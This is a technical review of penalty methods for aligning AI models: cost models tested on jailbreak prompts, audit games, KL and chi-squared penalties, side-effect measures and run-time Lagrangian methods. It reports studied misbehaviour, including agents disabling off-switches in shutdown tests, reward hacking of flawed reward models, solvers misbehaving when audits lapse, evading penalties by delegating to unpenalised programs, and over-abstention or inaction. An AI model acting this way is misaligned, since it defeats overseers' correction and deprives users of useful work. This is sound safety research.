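Pandit and colleagues' main result comes from a test on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play. On 120 such prompts that neither model was trained on, their model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. But the new cost model that scored the answers had also guided the training of their model.

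Human judges found a smaller but still large gap. On JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts, they rated 183 of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 114 for Safe RLHF. In side-by-side comparisons on 1,172 prompts, they found the new model's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the new model's win rate was 59%. Its win rate for helpfulness was 54%.

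The new model beat one trained with SACPO, another method for training language models under safety constraints, mostly on helpfulness, where its win rate was 60%. On harmlessness it won 554 comparisons and lost 509, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons can't show which change mattered. Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a model for each of the four combinations, and people judged the models' answers.

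| Cost model | Objective | Safe answers, authors' prompts | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

On the study's own prompts, changing only the penalty added 6 percentage points, changing only the cost model added 11, and changing both added 30. The same pattern appears on JailbreakBench, where an independent safety classifier ranked the four models in the same order. Both changes seem to matter, and the penalty helps much more when the cost model gives a good signal.

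The table is weaker evidence for the rectified shape of the penalty. If these runs used the negative budgets that the paper lists, the penalty never switched off. In that case, the last row combines the new cost model with a fixed linear weight of 20, and the table compares a strong fixed weight with an adjusted multiplier. There is also only one trained model per combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

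### Written rules

For agents that take actions, Li and Shi argue that designers should rely on rules where they can. They reason that a program can often detect a bad move reliably and with little computation, but can rarely determine whether an agent is making progress. For example, a program can detect that an agent handling a billing dispute phoned outside business hours without predicting how the dispute will end.

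The rule engine subtracts λ for a violation, such as changing a file without reading it first, and adds β when the agent carries out a required step, such as the identity check. The engine doesn't learn, so it always scores the same actions the same way, and a persuasive explanation from the agent doesn't change the score.

The paper condenses its experience into four design rules:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, not a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
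- Keep the reward for the outcome, so that the agent still has a reason to act.
- Reward the compliant action as well as penalising the violation.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant action early in training, with demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target that it cannot fake.

The drop in violations on TerminalBench is the paper's most realistic evidence. The agent trained with the penalty issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 for the agent trained only on outcomes, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. However, the model solved few of the tasks with or without the penalty, and Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet tested the penalty on a model that can solve most of them. Such a model might have more to gain from a destructive shortcut.

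### The inaction trap

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving model with each of five signals, running each three times. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run. The model lost all its success when they trained it only on a penalty. When they combined the penalty with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success.

Keeping the outcome reward may not always be enough to stop an agent from avoiding the actions that the rules cover. In a simulated airline's customer service, Li and Shi added general rules such as "confirm before calling", where "calling" means using a tool that changes a booking. The agent soon stopped using those tools at all. The paper describes these rules as unrelated to the reward, meaning that following them does not decide whether the task succeeds, but it describes the rules that worked elsewhere in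 the same way.

The collapse did not occur with more specific rules, such as requiring the agent to look up a reservation before changing it or forbidding changes to the cheapest tickets. But training with these rules did not beat training on outcomes alone, because an agent can follow the airline's rules and still make a change the customer doesn't want.

A penalty can also change behaviour without improving results. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair tasks that were far too difficult for it. With penalties for careless steps and credits for good ones, the model ran many more tests and made fewer untested edits. A model trained only on outcomes barely changed, and neither model fixed any of the bugs.

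Phasing out the penalty and the credit can also prevent over-compliance. In one set of file-handling tasks, leaving them in place led to needlessly long episodes. Once they are gone, though, compliance depends on habits from earlier training, which further training could erode.

Someone also has to write the rules. Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand. In one experiment, they replaced them with three general rules based on simple categories, such as whether a tool reads or changes data, and these worked almost as well. Both kinds of rules miss harms that nobody listed.

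### A model as its own judge

A language model could judge violations that are hard to put into rules. Li and Shi tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reviewed its own behaviour in customer-service tasks. It flagged every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. But after training on these flags, the model committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% of tasks completed when a rule supplied the penalty. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the wrong flags.

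The reported figures don't support the claim that the rule was decisive in every run. The success rate has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

The explanation is also doubtful. When Pandit and colleagues tested their cost model on 48 new examples, one of its 22 flags was wrong. That is a similar rate, yet the model worked well as a training signal. Whether the policy can learn to exploit the errors probably matters more, and this may be easier when the judge is a copy of the policy.

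The airline tasks show that a judge can be good at detection and still be a bad source of rewards. When the judge reviewed finished conversations, it predicted failures that broke no rule much better than the rules did. But when Li and Shi used the same judgements as a reward, the agent's success fell to zero, while training on outcomes alone raised average reward from 0.09 to 0.50.

### How likely detection has to be

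Rules and cost models can check every answer during training. For some requirements, a reliable check is too expensive for that, and only a sample of answers gets one. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, approach this problem through the economics of crime. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. An offence doesn't pay if

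probability of detection × penalty > gain

Agarwal and colleagues don't assume that a language model thinks this way. They use "incentive" to mean whatever makes training raise the probability of a behaviour.

The invented phone agent gains 0.2 in expected reward by skipping a check, so a penalty above 0.2 is enough if the bank detects every violation. The penalty has to exceed 2 if the bank reviews one call in ten, and 20 if it reviews one in a hundred.

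A rare, large penalty has the same average effect as a frequent, small one, but it is harder to learn from. Suppose the agent skips the check in four calls out of a group of eight. If the bank reviews one call in a hundred, there is a 96% chance that none of the four is penalized, and the agent then learns from the group that skipping the check leads to higher reward. When a penalty appears, it is so large that it dominates the update.

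False alarms weaken the deterrent further, because the agent sometimes pays the penalty even when it complies. The condition becomes

(detection rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty > gain

In the test on Safe RLHF data, Pandit and colleagues reported that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged 100% of unsafe answers and 91% of safe ones. If each flag subtracted a fixed amount from the reward, that amount would have to be more than 10 times the gain from an unsafe answer to deter it. Their own cost model flagged 98.5% of unsafe answers and 4.7% of safe ones, so 1.07 times the gain would be enough. Real cost models give graded scores, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest why the new penalty helped so much more when combined with the new cost model.

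### An auditor with its own incentives

So far, the detection rate has been fixed. Agarwal and colleagues study an auditor that is also a trained model and responds to rewards. A solver produces answers and behaves well with probability a. The auditor sends each answer for an expensive but reliable check with probability p.

The solver loses an amount G, the reward gap, if an audit exposes misconduct. Misconduct otherwise gains it an amount g, for example because people like confident answers even when they are wrong. On average, misconduct therefore changes the solver's reward by g − pG. If this is positive, the solver does best by always misbehaving, and if it is negative, by never misbehaving. The solver is indifferent when

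p = g/G

The auditor earns a bounty b for each case of misconduct it exposes, loses f for auditing a good answer, and pays k for every audit. Its expected gain from an audit is (1 − a)·b − a·f − k, which is zero when

a = (b − k)/(b + f)

When g is positive but smaller than G, and b is larger than k, neither side can settle on a single course of action. If the solver always behaved well, audits would only cost the auditor money, so the auditor would stop auditing. The solver would then gain by misbehaving, which would make audits worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

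Suppose the solver gains 2 from misconduct and the reward gap is 10. The audit rate is then 2/10, or 20%. If the auditor earns a bounty of 10, loses 5 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each audit, the solver behaves well 9/15 of the time, or 60%.

If the designers double the reward gap to 20 by making the penalty harsher, the audit rate falls to 10%. The solver still behaves well only 60% of the time, because neither g nor G appears in the formula for a. To improve conduct, the designers have to change the auditor's rewards. For example, a bounty of 100 would raise the rate of good conduct to 94%.

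Game theorists call this result the paradox of penalties. According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments with people have confirmed that higher punishments lead to fewer inspections, but the punishments also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

The paradox arises only because the auditor can choose to audit less often. If the audit rate stayed at 20%, any reward gap above 10 would make good conduct the solver's best choice. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a protocol that guarantees a minimum rate. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the others that isn't disclosed to either model in advance. With a share of 5% and a judge that makes no mistakes, a reward gap above 40 would deter a violation that gains the solver 2, even if the auditor never flagged anything.

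Their experiments instead change the rewards over time, for two reasons. First, the designers want a solver that behaves well and an auditor that rarely has to intervene, but under fixed rewards this is not an equilibrium as long as the solver can gain from misconduct. Second, models that learn in small steps don't reliably settle at the random equilibrium and may circle around it, much as a policy and its Lagrange multiplier do. A controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold both models near the behavior the designers want.

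### The coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, writes a program or abstains. The other, the auditor, reads the program and either writes a test that should expose a bug or abstains. Hidden tests then show whether the program is correct.

After each of the 80 training rounds, a controller estimated the quality of the results on held-out tasks. A correct answer counted as 1, a wrong answer that the auditor caught as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1 and an undetected wrong answer as −1. The controller then chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring sets with good or uncertain results so far.

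At the start of training, 61.9% of all samples were wrong programs. The table shows the share at the end, along with the rewards the solver received.

| Training | Reward for abstaining | Reward for a wrong program | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both models, binary rewards | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both models, default rewards | 0.1 | −1 if caught, 0.1 if not | 59.8% |
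| Both models, changing rewards | 0.1 to 0.55 | −1.8 to −0.4 if caught, −0.55 to 0.35 if not | 28.6% |

The changing rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best baseline, but the baselines are easier to beat than they look. In two of them, a wrong program gets the same reward as abstaining, so the solver has no reason to abstain.

The default rewards penalise wrong programs only when the auditor catches them. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and an uncaught wrong program gets the same reward as an abstention. Agarwal and colleagues say this is what their theory predicts, because auditing stopped being worthwhile as correct programs became more common. But the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out samples at the end. A simpler possible explanation is that the auditor fell into the inaction trap, since it lost 2 points for an invalid test and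 nothing for abstaining.

It is also unclear how much the controller contributed. It used each of the eight sets of rewards in 8 to 11 of the 80 rounds, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Averaged over the run, abstaining earned about 0.17 and an undetected wrong program about 0.02, so the solver had a reason to abstain that the default rewards did not provide. Fixed rewards with these averages might have worked just as well. None of the baselines tests this, and none penalises the solver for every wrong program, although the hidden tests would have made that possible. Each method also had only one training run.

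Rewarding abstention can easily make a model abstain too often. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and no penalty for errors, it abstained on 97.5% of samples. Only 1% of samples were wrong programs, but only 1.5% were correct.

The solver with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to attempt every held-out task, it failed 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks.

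On 400 new tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the solver produced wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for the model trained with binary rewards. But it solved fewer tasks because it abstained so often. When it had to attempt every task, it failed on 85%, about the same as the original model. Training seems to have taught the solver when to decline these harder problems, but not how to write better programs.

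## Penalising distance from a reference model and side effects

Detectors catch only the violations that someone has thought to define. The phone agent's designers may list skipped identity checks and calls outside business hours, but never think of an agent that settles disputes by wearing callers down. Two kinds of penalty are meant to cover harms that nobody listed. One penalises a policy for moving away from a reference model that people already trust, and the other penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires.

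### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a set of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximises an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits the others.

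They prove that if this process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute has reached its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility first rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5. But the objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the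 other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. The recommender doesn't quite meet these conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the loss stops at about 2.

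The model also assumes that the robot optimises without limit, that its objective never changes, and that all attributes compete for the same resources, though real attributes often don't. In this model, a penalty for a listed violation adds one more attribute to the objective. The penalty protects that attribute, but the theorem still applies to any attributes the objective still omits.

If the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in its objective would also be a gain in utility. But this can be very restrictive. With the starting values above, the recommender could not improve anything, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units and the other 2 are already in their best use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot can reach the best state if a person keeps changing which two attributes it may trade against each other while it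 holds the others fixed. Since nobody can tell a robot to hold constant something they haven't thought of, practical schemes penalise a measurable stand-in.

### How little the KL penalty can cost

The stand-in in ordinary language-model training is distance from a reference model. For a model that gives one answer y to a prompt, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all answers y

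and the designers subtract β times this from the reward. An answer that the reference model would hardly ever give costs more than a common one, whatever is wrong with it, and an answer that the reference model would never give costs infinitely much. No one has to list the harm.

However, the penalty grows slowly. If a policy moves a small probability α onto answers whose total probability q under the reference model was much smaller, the divergence is about α·log(α/q). Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore gives a divergence of 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

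Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that errors in a reward model can make the distance penalty useless. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error of at least x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

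For example, suppose that errors of size x or more have probability x⁻² under the reference model, so an error of at least a million has probability 10⁻¹². A policy that gives such answers with probability 0.001 raises its expected score by about 1,000. The divergence is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats, so β would have to be around 50,000 to offset the gain. Even that wouldn't be enough, because putting a probability of 0.00001 on an error of a billion adds 10,000 to the expected score and only about 0.0003 nats to the divergence. As the policy picks rarer and more extreme errors, its expected score rises while the divergence falls.

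Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, then for any target score and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. Users gain nothing from the higher score, because the policy answers almost exactly as the reference model does, except for a few answers that the reward model scores far too highly.

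The penalty works much better when the error has light tails. If errors of size x or more have probability e⁻ˣ, moving the same 0.001 of probability onto an error of a million adds about 1,000 nats to the divergence and 1,000 to the expected score, so the penalty exceeds the gain for any β above 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light tails, limiting the divergence also limits how far the expected score can rise. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the true value without limit.

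Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails are not enough without it. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value of answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes larger, normally distributed errors, but only on answers with values between −1 and 1. As the score needed to keep an answer rises, nearly all the answers kept are mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. The correct limit is 1, because a better answer needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, but more selection still stops helping.

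They also measured the tails of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected score.

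So the catastrophe doesn't seem to threaten these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists. Training has to sample an answer before it can make that answer more likely, and it would almost never sample one with a probability of one in a trillion.

The reassurance is limited too, because earlier work found that optimising small reward models too hard makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if errors were both light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new mistake. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to stop a very large loss from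 growing.

### Penalising the states that a policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the KL penalty. They observe that designers choose a reward because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But when Laidlaw et al. trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting.

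They measure this link as the correlation, corr, between the stated reward and the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/corr)·(gain in stated reward − √((1 − corr²)·χ²))

where each gain is relative to the reference policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It is the average of

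(frequency under the new policy) / (frequency under the reference policy) − 1

over everything the new policy does. The bound suggests subtracting λ·√χ² from the stated reward, with λ equal to √(1 − corr²) standard deviations of that reward. This comes to 0.6 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8, and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99.

The ratio in this formula has no logarithm, so χ² penalises rare behaviour far more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example with errors of a million, χ² is about a million and its square root is 1,000, while the KL divergence is 0.02. The theorem doesn't cover that example, because the errors have infinite variance. But any error with finite variance can add at most its standard deviation times √χ² to the expected score. This includes some heavy-tailed errors for which the KL penalty fails, such as those with tails of x⁻³.

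The other change is to compare the states visited instead of only the choices made in each state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but when an agent acts over many steps, small differences in its choices can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose stated reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step can still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

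Nobody can calculate these visiting frequencies directly in a complex environment, so a second neural network learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and its output estimates the ratio. The table shows the true reward in four environments. The chatbot's "true" reward comes from a larger reward model than the one used in training.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
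|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Stated reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as on choices |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on choices |

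Each of these penalties prevents the disasters in the second row. Most of the remaining improvement comes from comparing visited states, especially for insulin. Chi-squared does only slightly better than KL, and for the chatbot the difference is within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared works over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice. Each figure is for the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a penalty.

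### Relative reachability

A reference model helps only if a policy worth imitating already exists. Side-effect penalties instead compare the state of the world with what it would have been if the agent had taken a harmless action, usually doing nothing.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why it uses a penalty for side effects instead of a constraint. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a strict ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette. With a suitable penalty coefficient, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

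Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent can still reach. Let reach(x → y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't, or a number in between if longer routes count for less. The penalty for being in state s, when the baseline is state b, is λ times the average over all states y of

max(0, reach(b → y) − reach(s → y))

Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend. If we ignore the agent's position, the room has four states, all reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, so the measure is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so it is 0.75. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the baseline state is still reachable, is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

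Choosing a baseline is difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk past. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The table gives the results for relative reachability when longer routes count for less.

| Baseline | Compares the present state with | Sushi | Vase |
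|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi away from the customer | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

In the first case, eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so the agent prevents it. In the second, the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect at every later step. The agent collects its reward and then restores the world to the state it would have been in.

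On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while the two failures in the table scored 0. A badly designed penalty was therefore worse than none. A penalty helped in a third world, where the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nothing can move it. With all three baselines, relative reachability made the agent take the longer route, while the simpler measure failed. In every world, the researchers chose the λ that gave the best performance on a score hidden from the agent, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

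### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn, with a discount on later rewards, if it took action a in state s. The penalised reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

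where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The method, attainable utility preservation, rests on the idea that goals overlap. Spilt paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many tasks, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one as well, once the designers have worked out what that is. In tests on grid worlds, as few as five random rewards were enough.

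The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then avoiding the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In tests with the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the off-switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. However, penalising gains also means penalising improvements that people would welcome.

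The basic version still failed the shutdown test because the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the formula measures almost no difference between disabling it immediately and waiting. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step spent switched on, disabling the switch on the first step gives a penalty of 1 before scaling. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The proposed solution is to compare the two alternatives after each is followed by several steps of inaction, but this requires a model that can predict what will happen.

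Too large a coefficient λ can also produce the inaction trap. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent's chance to earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore λ and the total reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes its task when λ is above 1.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns keep evolving without the agent. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is much better evidence than results from a handful of small grids, though SafeLife is still far simpler than a real-world task such as a phone call.

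### Objections to side-effect penalties

Stepwise inaction avoids both failures in the table, but doing nothing can be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car causes no extra damage compared with that baseline. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define a safe default like this for each task, which is part of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid.

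The stepwise baseline also removes any reason for the agent to clean up after itself, because anything it has knocked over becomes part of the baseline for its next step. Relative reachability then neither rewards nor penalises cleaning, and attainable utility preservation may even penalise it, since cleaning changes what the agent can do. The inaction baseline would encourage the agent to undo its damage, but also to undo the benefits of its task, because neither formula distinguishes between them.

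Another objection is that an agent could avoid both penalties by delegating its work, because the measures track only what that agent can reach or achieve. If it starts a second program that carries no penalty, and the program's actions leave the first agent's abilities about the same, the penalty stays small however much the program changes for everyone else. Extending the comparison over several steps partly addresses this, because it picks up the program's later effects on the first agent. It would still miss a program that acts to keep the first agent's abilities at their old level. The grid worlds can't show how serious this problem is, because their agents can only move or wait.

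Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They judged the early results promising but found that important problems remained unsolved, and they traced these problems to basic design decisions such as the ones above.

### Language models as overseers

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the difference between its score and the score of a cautious baseline action, summed over all overseers. At each step, the system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

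After each step, λ changes by η·(loss − d), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and d is the acceptable average. This is almost the same rule that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier in training, but here it runs while the system is in use. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

average loss ≤ d + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the baseline. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has picked. It requires a baseline action that never causes a loss, and overseers that give every other action a different score from the baseline.

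They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical annotations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for matters such as honesty and fairness. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The 15% target did not reduce the reward, while the 5% target reduced it from 54 to about 40.

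These results are better than the theorem guarantees. The step size was 0.1, so even if λ̄ were only 1, the bound after 100 steps would be 11 percentage points above the target. The test also provides little evidence about harms that nobody listed. A violation detector based on a fixed list of categories determined both the loss and the baseline, which was the action with the fewest violations. Attainable utility preservation, which used random rewards, needed no such list. Overman and Bayati note that their method suits frequent, observable violations better than rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

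### How much an objective would have to specify

All these penalties assume that writing down everything that matters is impractical. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. In their model, an agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy that maximises a fixed objective, which scores only outcomes.

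They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An agent counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold v, which lies between these two levels. Their main theorem is that avoiding catastrophe requires an objective that contains at least

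(1/p)·D_KL(v ‖ u)

bits of information about what the designers want. Here u is slightly above the expected true reward from pursuing a random objective, and the divergence is between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The other factor, p, measures how achievable outcomes are. For any single outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over environments. The largest such number is p. If most outcomes are out of reach, the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly so that the best one within reach is also safe.

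Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on v, u and p. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts for a coding agent that maintains a power grid, but only as rough illustrations.

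The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, with p now measuring how achievable a whole group is. The paper argues that groups are about as hard to reach as single outcomes, but this follows from its assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. A broad group such as "the dispute is settled and nobody is worse off" might be achievable half of the time, which would make the bound 8 bits.

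The theorem still applies to a penalty on outcomes, because such a penalty is part of the objective and helps only through the information it adds. A KL penalty is different because it limits the policy directly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the objective contains, some objective combined with some strength of KL penalty does better than acting without any information, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. They call this Goldilocks' law, because a penalty that is too weak leads back to catastrophe and one that is too strong removes the benefit. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists, but not how to find it.

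## Penalties applied at run time

Most of the penalties described so far act only during training. Designers can instead freeze a model's weights and apply the penalty whenever someone uses the model. The frozen model proposes several answers or actions, other models score each one for reward and cost, and the system picks the one with the best penalised score. Overman and Bayati's game-playing agents worked this way. Unlike a term in the training reward, such a penalty applies to every decision. It is also easy to change, so a bank that tightens its rules can raise λ immediately, without retraining anything.

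### The best policy under a KL penalty

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the constrained problem of Safe RLHF, with the frozen model as the reference for the KL penalty. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the policy's probabilities, and the KL term makes the objective concave. Therefore, if some policy has an average cost below the limit d, strong duality holds and a single multiplier λ gives the solution.

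For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same exponential form as the follower's best response in the game that Wang and colleagues describe, with r − λc as the reward. For a given prompt, let Z be the average of exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) over answers y from the frozen model, and define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r − λc = β·log(π_λ/π_ref) + β·log Z. If we put this into the objective for any other policy π, we get

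expected (r − λc) − β·D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·D_KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The choice of π affects only the last divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimal policy. Adding 1 to an answer's cost divides its probability, relative to the other answers, by exp(λ/β).

To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues minimise

g(λ) = β·(average of log Z over prompts) + λd

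The slope of g is d minus the expected cost under π_λ, and its second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β. Variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the expected cost, and a binary search can find the λ that meets the budget.

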